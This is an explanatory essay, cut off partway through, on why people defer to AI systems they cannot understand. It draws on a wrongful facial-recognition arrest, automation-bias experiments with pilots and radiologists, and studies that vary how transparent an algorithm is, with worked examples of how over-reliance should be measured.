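# Explainability and over-trust in AI: why people defer to systems they cannot understand

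## The claim and the terms it depends on

AI systems now advise people on medical scans, loan applications, legal questions and police investigations. Most people who take the advice cannot follow how the system arrived at it. Explainability research, a branch of computer science, tries to give them an explanation they can use. Over-trust is the belief that a system is more reliable than it is, and psychologists studied it in pilots and air traffic controllers long before there were chatbots. One popular view is that people defer to AI because they cannot understand it, and that they would defer less if somebody explained it to them. Researchers have tested parts of that view, with mixed results.

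### A 93% match

Shortly before midnight on November 2, 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave the restaurant with him. The next day a police officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. In December a sergeant at the Jacksonville sheriff's office emailed the investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, that a facial recognition program had found a 93% match to Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers. O'Connell phoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon said he lived more than 300 miles away, had never been to the town and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell replied, as Dillon remembers it, "I'm convinced it's you." Deputies arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

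Dillon's lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union allege this in their *First Amended Complaint* (2026). The 93% figure also appears in a police report. Citing that report, Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man as a Child Abductor* (2026) describes the software as concluding "with 93 percent confidence" that Dillon was the man. Most readers would interpret the number the same way.

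A facial recognition program turns each face into a numerical code, compares the code from the suspect's picture with the codes in a database, and returns a list of the closest. The score measures how close two codes are, so it is wrong to read it as the chance that the two pictures show the same person. One database open to the Jacksonville sheriff's office held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If only one wrong image in a million scored as high as Dillon's did (an invented rate, for illustration), a search there would still turn up about 38 of them. If the culprit is not in the database, every face on the list is wrong.

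According to the ACLU, O'Connell had evidence against the match within a month. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county in the three days around the incident, and the restaurant's manager had described the man as a regular customer. The manager did pick Dillon's photograph out of six and wrote that she was 100% sure. But it was included only because a program had found that Dillon resembled the man in the footage, so her choice largely repeated the program's error.

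Dillon's lawyers partly blame the system's opacity. They argue that an officer who receives a "93% match" from a program that even its operators cannot understand has no way to judge how reliable the number is. They may be right, but one case cannot establish this, because other factors could have influenced the police. A sergeant had passed the number on, allegedly without any caveat, a witness had agreed with the match, and officers can want to close a case for reasons unrelated to software.

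O'Connell's department also had a rule, a written order that allows officers to treat facial recognition results only as leads. Police in Florence, Kentucky, have a similar policy, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio. They arrested him in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque after a face match, and he later showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let the suit go ahead in November 2026 and ruled that police may not arrest anyone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

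### The claim in five steps

Spelled out, the popular explanation for cases like Dillon's goes like this:

1. People cannot follow how the system works.
2. Because they cannot follow it, they cannot check its outputs.
3. They read their own failure to understand it as a sign that it is superior to them.
4. Hearing that the system is smart strengthens that impression.
5. So they accept its wrong outputs along with its right ones, and explanations they could understand would help.

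Any step in the argument can fail while the others hold, so evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole argument.

People can sometimes check a system's output without understanding how the system works. A driver who has no idea how a navigation app picks a route can still see that the bridge ahead is closed. The effort a person needs to find out whether an output is right is called the verification cost. O'Connell could not look inside the facial recognition program, but he could ask for licence plate data, and did. For a shadow on a lung scan, verification may require a biopsy. The verification cost is very different in these two cases, although the software's inner workings are equally obscure in both.

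A more psychological idea is that people read their own confusion as a sign of the machine's superiority. This idea has at least one rival. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), by researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, proposes that when people know little about a particular system, they fall back on their general beliefs about machines. Someone who tends to trust machines will start out trusting this one, while someone who doesn't will start out wary. As people learn more about the system, their general beliefs should matter less. This is a theoretical proposition, not an experimental result. If it is correct, people who don't understand a system rely more on whatever attitude they already had, and there is no reason to expect that attitude to be awe.

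Framing is what people hear about a system before or while they use it, such as a description of it as smart. It could make people defer to a system more, whether or not they find the system hard to understand. For example, people might defer more to a calculator they understand well if it had a grand name.

The last step combines a diagnosis with a remedy, and either could be right without the other. People might over-rely on AI for exactly the reasons given, but explanations might still fail to help, for instance because people find them persuasive without learning anything that would expose an error. An explanation might also help someone who relied on the system only because they were in a hurry and never thought it superior.

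### Black boxes and explanations

A black box is a system whose outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. The usual contrast is with a "white box" such as a small decision tree. If a bank's rule is to refuse anyone who earns under £20,000 and owes more than £5,000, a refused applicant can see which conditions led to the decision. A deep neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, passes its input through many layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights and passes on the result. There are often so many units that a person could not take in the whole calculation even with every number printed out, so the system would remain a black box even if it were fully disclosed.

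People put up with black boxes because they often predict better than white boxes. However, the Air Force researchers note that the trade-off between accuracy and clarity is less straightforward than engineers used to think.

A system can also be a black box because nobody passed on the information. The ACLU alleges that O'Connell never learned how many candidates the search had returned or how the others had scored. He needed no mathematics to understand those facts, and if he had known that the list held, say, forty other people with scores in the nineties, he might have read his 93% differently. So "people cannot follow the system" covers some cases that a short email would fix and others that no disclosure would.

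An explanation is information given to a user about why a system produced a particular output. It can be a list of the factors that counted most, a heat map laid over a photograph, or a similar case from the past. A rationale is an explanation written in ordinary sentences, like the ones chatbots produce. A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the output, while an unfaithful one only sounds plausible. If a program matched two faces because the lighting was similar but displayed the caption "matched on eyes and jaw", its explanation would be easy to understand but false.

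Writers in the field use the neighbouring words loosely. The Air Force researchers pin them down by asking where each thing happens:

- **Explainability** is on the machine's side: the output, in words, pictures or numbers, of the criteria that the model used.
- **Interpretability** is on the user's side: how the person processes that output.
- **Understanding** is the result, a mental model of the system that then shapes the person's attitude to it.
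- **Transparency** is the name for the whole process.

Many computer scientists apply "interpretable" to the model itself and would call the bank's decision tree interpretable because people can read it. The definition that includes the user is more useful here because it shows where an explanation can go wrong. Suppose the face program highlights the area around the eyes. The highlight may accurately show which part of the image the program relied on, but the officer reads it as "the eyes match" and wrongly concludes that the program compares faces roughly as he would, only more carefully. The explanation has left him with more confidence in the system and a worse understanding of it.

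Experiments with people could test whether they actually do this, but there are surprisingly few. According to counts that the Air Force researchers cite, less than 1% of explainable AI studies involve users interacting with the models.

### Trust is a belief and reliance is an act

Trust is a person's belief that a system will give good outputs. Reliance is acting on an output, whatever the person believes about the system. The two often go together, but a study that measures only one may not support conclusions about the other.

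Over-trust can occur without over-reliance, which is accepting a system's output when it is wrong. For example, a pharmacist might believe that her hospital's dose-checking program never makes a mistake, when it gets one prescription in fifty wrong. She over-trusts the program, but she doesn't over-rely on it, because the hospital also requires her to work out every dose by hand and she catches the errors.

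An insurance clerk might know that the claims software is wrong on one file in five and still click "accept" on every file, because checking one takes ten minutes and his manager allows him two. He over-relies on the software without over-trusting it. Telling him more about how it works would change nothing, because he still wouldn't have time to check.

The clerk's case also shows that over-reliance need not be foolish. If he would get one file in three wrong on his own with two minutes per file, accepting everything is the best he can do. The term refers to accepting wrong outputs, whether or not the person had good reason to accept them.

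The opposite error, under-reliance, is rejecting a system's output when it is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right outputs and rejecting the wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental papers that tried to measure appropriate reliance and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal it. A person may report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them. So when a study finds that explanations "increase trust", it is still unclear whether the explanations improved people's decisions or changed them at all.

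### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary information, or to stop looking for such information. If the ACLU's account is accurate, the Dillon investigation may show both. O'Connell went ahead despite having the licence plate results. He also allegedly never asked McDonald's for its mobile ordering records or looked through older footage for a man the manager had seen several times before.

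The bias leads to two kinds of error, and experimenters have observed both in pilots. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong prompt. For example, a spell-checker underlines a correctly spelled surname and the writer changes it. Dillon's arrest was also an error of commission. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, a writer types "form" for "from", sees no red line, and sends the letter with the mistake in it.

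Explaining each output could reduce errors of commission without reducing errors of omission, because when a system fails to flag a real problem, there is usually no output to explain. A separate, general account of what the system tends to miss might do more to reduce errors of omission.

Automation bias is a tendency in a person, and it is one cause of over-reliance, the behavior that experimenters count. Another cause is a short time limit, such as two minutes.

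Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does better. Rejecting an algorithm that does worse is reasonable and doesn't count as aversion. Aversion produces under-reliance, and it complicates the five-step claim because people who reject an algorithm may understand it no better than people who follow it.

The same person can trust a machine too much and later trust it too little. The Air Force researchers describe a pattern that psychologists call the perfect automation schema, which combines high expectations of machines with the all-or-none belief that one should abandon a machine if it makes an error. Someone with that outlook could over-rely on a system on Monday, see it fail on Tuesday, and reject its correct advice for the rest of the week.

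### How to measure over-reliance

Counting how often people agree with a system does not show whether they rely on it too much.

A user makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from a system that is right on 80 of them. She accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question means giving the right one, so she scores 72 + 8 = 80. After the designers add an explanation to each answer, she accepts 76 of the right answers and 19 of the wrong ones.

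| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 12 | 19 |
| Agreement with the system | 84 | 95 |
| Under-reliance | 8 of 80 (10%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Over-reliance | 12 of 20 (60%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| User's score | 80 | 77 |

With the explanations, the user makes four fewer errors of under-reliance but seven more of over-reliance, and so does worse overall. Agreement has still gone up by 11 points, and a designer who looked only at that number, or at a questionnaire on which the user reported more trust, would call the explanations a success.

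Let *A* be the number of answers on which the user agrees with the system, *W* the number the system gets wrong, and *b* the number of wrong answers the user accepts. The user is right when she accepts a right answer, which happens *A* − *b* times, and when she rejects a wrong one, which happens *W* − *b* times. Her score is therefore *A* + *W* − 2*b*. Knowing how often she agrees is not enough to determine her score, because it also depends on *b*. A user who agrees with this system exactly 80 times could have accepted all the right answers and none of the wrong ones, for a score of 100, or all 20 wrong answers and only 60 right ones, for a score of 60.

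The score alone is also incomplete. The user in the first column scores 80, but so would somebody who accepted every answer without reading it, with an over-reliance of 100%. Raees and Papangelis found the accuracy of final decisions in 16 of their 22 papers, more than any other measure, and they point out that it does not separate appropriate reliance from mere reliance. They make the same objection to the "switch fraction", the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice, because it doesn't show whether the changes were improvements.

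Counting over-reliance and under-reliance separately solves most of this. What it cannot reveal is whether the system had any influence. Of the 12 wrong answers that the user accepted at first, some may be mistakes she would have made alone. To find out, experimenters ask people to answer once by themselves and again after seeing the advice, and 20 of the 22 papers did so. Two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 then look only at cases where the person and the system started out disagreeing and one of them was right:

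- **Relative AI reliance**: when the person was wrong and the system right, how often did the person switch?
- **Relative self-reliance**: when the person was right and the system wrong, how often did the person hold firm?

Suppose that, before the designers added any explanations, the user had first answered all 100 questions alone and got 72 right: 60 of the 80 that the system got right and 12 of the 20 that it got wrong. Suppose also that she never dropped an answer that the system shared. The system could then correct her on 20 questions. She ended up accepting 72 right answers instead of 60, so she switched on 12 of the 20, a relative AI reliance of 60%. The system could mislead her on 12 questions. She gave up her own right answer on 4 and kept it on 8, a relative self-reliance of 67%. She accepted 12 wrong answers in total, but 8 of them were mistakes she had already made alone.

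Thirteen of the papers in the review reported over-reliance and ten reported relative AI reliance, so two studies that both report a change in "reliance" may not have measured the same thing. No formula can fix another limitation, which is that the participants in 20 of the 22 papers were lay people or crowd workers. A detective writing a warrant has both expertise and a stake in the task, and about half of the papers acknowledge that such participants had little of either.

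## How being unable to check a system leads people to follow it

The first two steps of the claim are that people cannot follow how a system works and therefore cannot check its outputs. For example, a family doctor might photograph a mole and get the answer "benign" from a program, with no reasons. She can compare the answer with her own impression of the mole, look at how often the program has been right before, or go by what colleagues and the manufacturer say about the program. If the program had also given a reason, such as the mole's regular border, she could have checked that reason by looking at the border.

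Her own impression helps less than one might expect. Suppose she is right about 70% of moles on her own, the program is right about 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 moles, both are right on 56 and both are wrong on 6, so when they agree, the answer is right about 90% of the time. When they disagree, the program is right on 24 moles and she is right on 14. She should therefore usually defer to the program, unless she has another reason to trust her own judgment, such as long experience with that kind of mole.

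If she accepts every answer, she is right 80% of the time instead of 70%, so deferring is reasonable here, as it could be for the insurance clerk with two minutes per file.

A doctor who uses a program to assess moles can have trouble finding out how accurate it has been. Doctors rarely biopsy a mole they believe to be harmless, so she may not learn of a missed cancer for years. People can also misjudge how well a system is performing. In a study by Green and Chen (2019), people who made predictions with the help of a risk-assessment algorithm could not tell how accurate its predictions or their own were, and they did not adjust their reliance on it to its performance. The doctor can still consult the program's reputation easily, but that may be based on a different version of the program or a different kind of patient.

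### When a check pays

Suppose the doctor now has a way to check the program's answers, such as an explanation, a magnifying lens or a colleague. The check flags half of the program's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. She accepts every unflagged answer and judges the flagged moles herself, with her usual 70% accuracy. The right-hand column shows what happens if the check flags only a tenth of the wrong answers, so that right and wrong answers are equally likely to be flagged.

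| Out of 1,000 answers | Flags half of the wrong answers | Flags a tenth of the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 720 | 720 |
| Right answers flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 100 | 20 |
| Flagged moles she gets right herself | 126 | 70 |
| Total right | 846 (84.6%) | 790 (79%) |

With the useful check, she beats both her own 70% and the program's 80%. With the useless one, she does slightly worse than if she had accepted every answer, because she replaces a random tenth of the program's answers with her own, which are worse on average.

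A flag does good when it lands on a wrong answer and the doctor then gets the mole right. It does harm when it lands on a right answer and she then gets the mole wrong. Let *s* be the system's accuracy, *u* the user's accuracy alone, *h* the share of wrong answers that the check flags and *f* the share of right answers that it flags. The gain over simply following the system is

(1 − *s*) × *h* × *u* − *s* × *f* × (1 − *u*).

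For the useful check, the gain is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.046, the 4.6 points by which she beats the program. The gain is positive only if *h*/*f* is greater than *s*(1 − *u*) / [*u*(1 − *s*)], which here is about 1.7. So the check helps her only if it flags wrong answers at more than about 1.7 times the rate at which it flags right ones. This threshold rises as the system gets better relative to the user.

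An explanation helps people check a system only to the extent that it helps them tell wrong outputs from right ones. If a program gives a doctor a neat, medical-sounding reason for every answer, the doctor has more to read but is no better at telling which answers to doubt.

The table generously assumes that the doctor is as accurate on the moles the program gets wrong as on the ones it gets right. A mole that the program gets wrong may well be hard for her too. If she is right on only half of those moles and on three quarters of the others, she still scores 70% alone, but the useful check raises her score to 83% instead of 84.6%.

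Now suppose that the program is right only 60% of the time, but the doctor believes it is right 90% of the time. She accepts all its answers and expects to get 90 moles in 100 right. She gets 60 right, but would have got 70 right on her own. Her deference is sensible given what she believes, but it is over-trust because the belief is false.

Her mistake also makes checking look pointless. The useful check would raise her accuracy from 60% to 72.2%, but by her reckoning it would raise it only from 90% to 90.8%, which is hardly worth a minute per mole. If she skips it, she also loses a chance to find out that she is wrong about the program, because the check would flag 26 moles in 100 when she expected 14.

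### Errors with the right answer on the screen

Psychologists first measured automation bias in simulated cockpits in the 1990s, with aids much simpler than current AI. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared students flying with and without a computer that monitored the flight. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and, at the same time, press a button whenever their plane passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid was not completely reliable, but that the gauges and the map always were.

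The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). All but one of the students with the aid followed at least one wrong instruction, and on average they followed 3.92 of the six (65%), although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

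The students underrated the aid. It was 94% reliable both at announcing events and in the instructions it gave, but their average estimates were 81% and 82%. Like the clerk, they over-relied on a system without over-trusting it. Belief still played some part, since students who thought that following the aid made them more accurate also made more errors.

Students without the aid outperformed those who had it on the events where the aid failed, but over all 100 events the aided group did better, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7, according to the NASA report. The 1999 paper's abstract leaves out this distinction and says that the unaided students did better. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so the aided students did about as well as if they had always obeyed it. Unlike the doctor with her mole, they had a perfectly reliable way to check the aid and could have done much better.

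Professional pilots made similar errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots who were used to computerised cockpits in simulated flights. Aviation Today (2000) describes one event in which the crew-alerting display showed a false engine fire message. During preparation, the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Almost all of them shut the engine down anyway. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a message was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire. Mosier and colleagues also found that some pilots, when asked to describe their decisions, remembered seeing confirming signs that had never been there.

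To find out whether these people had seen the contrary evidence and dismissed it or had never looked, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which they hear a bang in flight and smell smoke. The flight computer recommends shutting down engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The students made 18 choices, each with different figures for how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), they averaged 0.01. They mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. People also showed no overall preference for the computer in scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor, although they leaned towards whichever source recommended doing something.

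Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to look. The scenarios count against the simple claim that people follow a system because they cannot check it. Nobody told the students how the flight computer reached its verdict, yet they did not favour it, and they needed only its stated reliability to judge it. But the students were answering a questionnaire without having to fly, and a busy pilot may never compare two reliability figures.

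### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

A doctor reading a scan can't check it against a gauge that is always right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

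| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had been practising for more than 15 years on average, but was still right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists also rejected nearly one in five correct suggestions, so they were not simply copying. Over the last 40 images, the inexperienced readers were right about 62% of the time, when accepting every suggestion would have given them 70%.

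Ten right answers in a row also gave them a misleading record. A system that is wrong 30% of the time would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time, so the radiologists had good reason to expect better than what followed. The experimenters had put them in the position of the doctor who believes 90% when the truth is 60%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that the figures measure how doctors respond to supposed AI advice and cannot be applied directly to a system in use. The system was also not a pure black box, since RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, shows an interface with a heat map laid over the image.

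Comparing right with wrong suggestions does not show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have misread unaided. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports an experiment with an unaided baseline, in which nine doctors read brain scans from the same 20 cases with and without AI. The AI had wrongly marked some of the scans as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. When they could see the false marks, they did so in only 7. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

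The groups are very small, but the pattern fits step 2 fairly well if "check" means checking the output. The veterans knew more about arteries than the juniors, so they could see for themselves that a marked spot was harmless. Nothing suggests that they understood the software any better.

### Fewer people answer "I don't know"

People who can't check an answer can also decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do so when an AI answer is available. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult a chatbot or, in experiment 4, saw its answer automatically. The researchers picked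 details that people seldom write about online and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time. Participants never saw the model's name.

In experiments 2 to 4, half the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
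|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

"I don't know" answers almost disappeared in every version of the experiment when people had the AI. Across experiments 2 to 4, without money at stake, people who had no AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people who had it got 9.2%, so some must have given up answers they would have got right alone. In experiment 2, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and the average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

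Putting money at stake helped a little. In experiments 2 and 3, people who could win or lose money consulted the AI less often (4.5 times in six instead of 5.3, in experiment 3). In all three experiments, people with AI were also right more often when money was at stake. The researchers had predicted that money would make people decline to answer more often and that AI would weaken this effect, but the effect of money, where there was one, was about the same size with and without AI. Paid participants with AI still declined far less often than those without it, and they lost money as a result. In experiment 3 they lost an average of about 6 cents per question, compared with half a cent for those without AI.

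Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice cannot count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. This doesn't follow, since the participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had rigged the questions. They had to rely on their general knowledge of chatbots, which are often good at trivia. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were frequently right on the rest. It would have been reasonable to expect similar accuracy from the model in the study, even though that expectation was wrong.

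A confidence of 76 is harder to excuse, especially from people who had half-remembered a different colour. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes a similar result from an experiment by Ong and colleagues, in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. Their confidence rose with AI even in cases where they had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

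In the film experiments, every participant with AI had the same unexplained chatbot, so the results show that people deferred to it but not that its opacity was the cause. Perhaps they would have copied a stranger's answer or a misprinted answer sheet just as readily. The researchers leave open whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an answer when one was on the screen, or took fluent writing as a sign of knowledge.

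### Other causes of the same errors

The cockpit aid was very easy to understand. It announced when a gauge went into the red, and the gauge was on the same screen. People still made errors by following it, so something other than opacity can produce automation bias. According to Aviation Today, Skitka's explanations include wanting to save effort and slacking off when someone else shares the job. She also thought people treat computers as authorities smarter than themselves, which is closer to step 3 of the claim.

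In the NASA report, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, though this is only a correlation. Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable, however, double-checked more and made fewer errors. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which Marcoccia and colleagues cite, holding people accountable for accuracy did reduce their errors. So responsibility probably matters, but telling people they are accountable may not be enough to make them feel responsible.

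Skitka also tested several remedies on 144 students, a third of whom flew alone and the rest in pairs. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid made a difference. Students given ordinary training followed 3.84 of six wrong instructions, and those trained that they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Telling students about automation bias lowered the number to 2.59. None of the remedies reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid did not alert them.

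Knowing that a system makes mistakes may encourage checking in office work as well. In *Check the box!* (2023), an experiment on choosing job candidates with AI, one group learned that the system made errors. In the first task, its members clicked through the detailed information 22 times on average, compared with 12 times in the control group and 14.5 in a group made responsible for the decision. This is weak evidence at best, because each group had only about 30 people and individuals differed widely.

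Automation bias is often blamed on time pressure and workload. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites work by Heudel and colleagues, who report that the bias is worse under time pressure, in ambiguous cases, and where the software makes acceptance the default. The evidence on workload is less clear. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) describes an experiment with the alerts that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug. Participants missed prescribing errors when no alert appeared and acted on incorrect alerts. The researchers expected harder tasks and interruptions to make this worse, but neither did. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors.

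### Experiments that vary opacity

To find out whether opacity itself makes people defer to a system, researchers have to vary how much people can see of its workings while keeping its advice the same. None of the experiments described so far did this, and only a few researchers have.

A field experiment at Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade, comes close to testing this claim. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, compared two programs that recommended how many items to send to each shop. One used a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales, which employees could understand. The other used a machine-learning model that they could not. Employees accepted more of the machine-learning model's recommendations, as the claim predicts, and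 made better decisions as a result. Interviews suggested that they had no way to dispute that model's reasoning, but when they could see how the averaging worked, they made up stories about why a recommendation was wrong and overruled it, often mistakenly.

Opacity was not the only difference, though. Brown explains in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article for MIT's business school, that the black box also used 16 weeks of data and information on promotions and holidays. Employees also knew that their colleagues had helped develop and test it.

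In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) gave every group the same advice but varied what they told each group about the algorithm behind it. They asked 509 people to forecast demand for ten products from past sales, then showed them the algorithm's forecasts and let them revise their own. One group learned nothing about the algorithm. Another learned that it took the average of the last ten periods. A third learned that it was a neural network and got the calculations needed to reproduce its forecasts. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice. For example, someone who first forecast 600, saw 800 and settled on 700 had moved 50% of the way.

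People with no explanation moved 49.3% of the way toward the algorithm's forecast. Those who knew about the average moved 36.5%, and those who knew about the neural network moved 55.6%. People therefore deferred to an unexplained method more than to a simple one they knew about, but less than to a complicated one they knew about. Opacity alone can't explain this pattern, because both explanations should then have reduced reliance. What people learned about the algorithm mattered more than whether they learned anything. Many thought an average was too simple, but it was the best available forecast, and the group that knew about it made the largest errors.

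That experiment gave only good advice, so it measured reliance but could not show whether opacity makes people accept bad advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) included bad advice. In the first of its four experiments, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a model. Some saw the model's formula, with the weight it gave to each feature, and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone. The model used either two features or eight. Ten of the test apartments were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

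People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did. On unusual apartments, people who could see a formula corrected the model's mistakes less than people who could not. This is the opposite of what we would expect if being unable to check a system led people to follow it.

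The researchers suspected that people overlooked the strange layouts because the formulas gave them so much to read. In a later experiment, they added a line of text pointing out that those apartments were unusual. This let people know which predictions to doubt without explaining how the model worked, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared.

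## Why a system people do not understand can seem smarter than they are

The experiments with apartment prices and sales forecasts give little support to the idea that people follow a system simply because its workings are hidden. Opacity could still lead to deference indirectly, if people take their own failure to understand a system as a sign that it is smarter than they are (step 3 of the claim).

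### Three judgements that are easy to confuse

A person may judge that they cannot follow how a system works, that it gets very good results, or that it gets better results than they do. They can make any of these judgements without the others. Someone may have no idea how an astrology app produces its predictions and still think they are worthless. A professional translator may admire a translation program but be sure that she does better work. A shopkeeper who understands addition knows that his calculator is better at it than he is.

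*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that people ask others for advice less often when they are confident in their own ability, and more often when they are confident in the quality of the advice. So a person might defer to a system because she thinks highly of it or because she doubts her own ability. Researchers who ask only how intelligent a system seems will miss the second reason.

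### Gurus and meaningless equations

The idea that people admire what they can't understand is older than chatbots. In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber (2010) observes that people usually consider obscurity a flaw in writing, but that readers of intellectual gurus often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". He attributes this to how people trust and interpret others.

Suppose a student has heard that a philosopher is brilliant. She reads a page of his and can't make sense of it. The page could be bad or too deep for her, and because she already trusts him, she decides it is too deep. She then tells her friends how profound the book is, and they open it with an even higher opinion of him. Sperber argues that admiration can grow this way until it far exceeds what the writing deserves.

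The student needed a reason to trust the philosopher before she read him. If she had found the same page in an anonymous pamphlet and not understood it, she would probably have blamed the writing.

Eriksson (2012), a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that people there were too impressed by mathematics. To test this in *The nonsense math effect*, he asked 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two pieces of research from their abstracts, on a scale from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among foragers and the other was about how a criminal record affects job seekers. He added a sentence to one of the two, chosen at random, presenting a mathematical model of "sequential effects" with an equation. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

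| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 points |

The equation helped among people with degrees in the humanities, social science and "other" fields, but not among those most likely to understand it. The study included too few medics to say much about them. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

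This result fits step 3, but it also fits other explanations. Eriksson did not test a version with an irrelevant sentence in plain words, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the mathematics. Some participants may have reasonably assumed that researchers who had also built a model had done more work. Eriksson notes that he did not test the mechanism, and that people with mathematical degrees may differ from the others in more than their training. His participants also judged the quality of somebody's research, which is closer to "it is very capable" than to "it is more capable than I am".

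### The robot that displayed numbers

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), a study of explainable AI (XAI), bears more directly on the claim about AI. Participants imagined being space explorers trapped in a dome, with their food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that went to fetch the food, not always successfully. All three robots made identical moves. One gave reasons for its moves in sentences, one only announced them ("I will move right"), and one displayed a row of unlabeled numbers.

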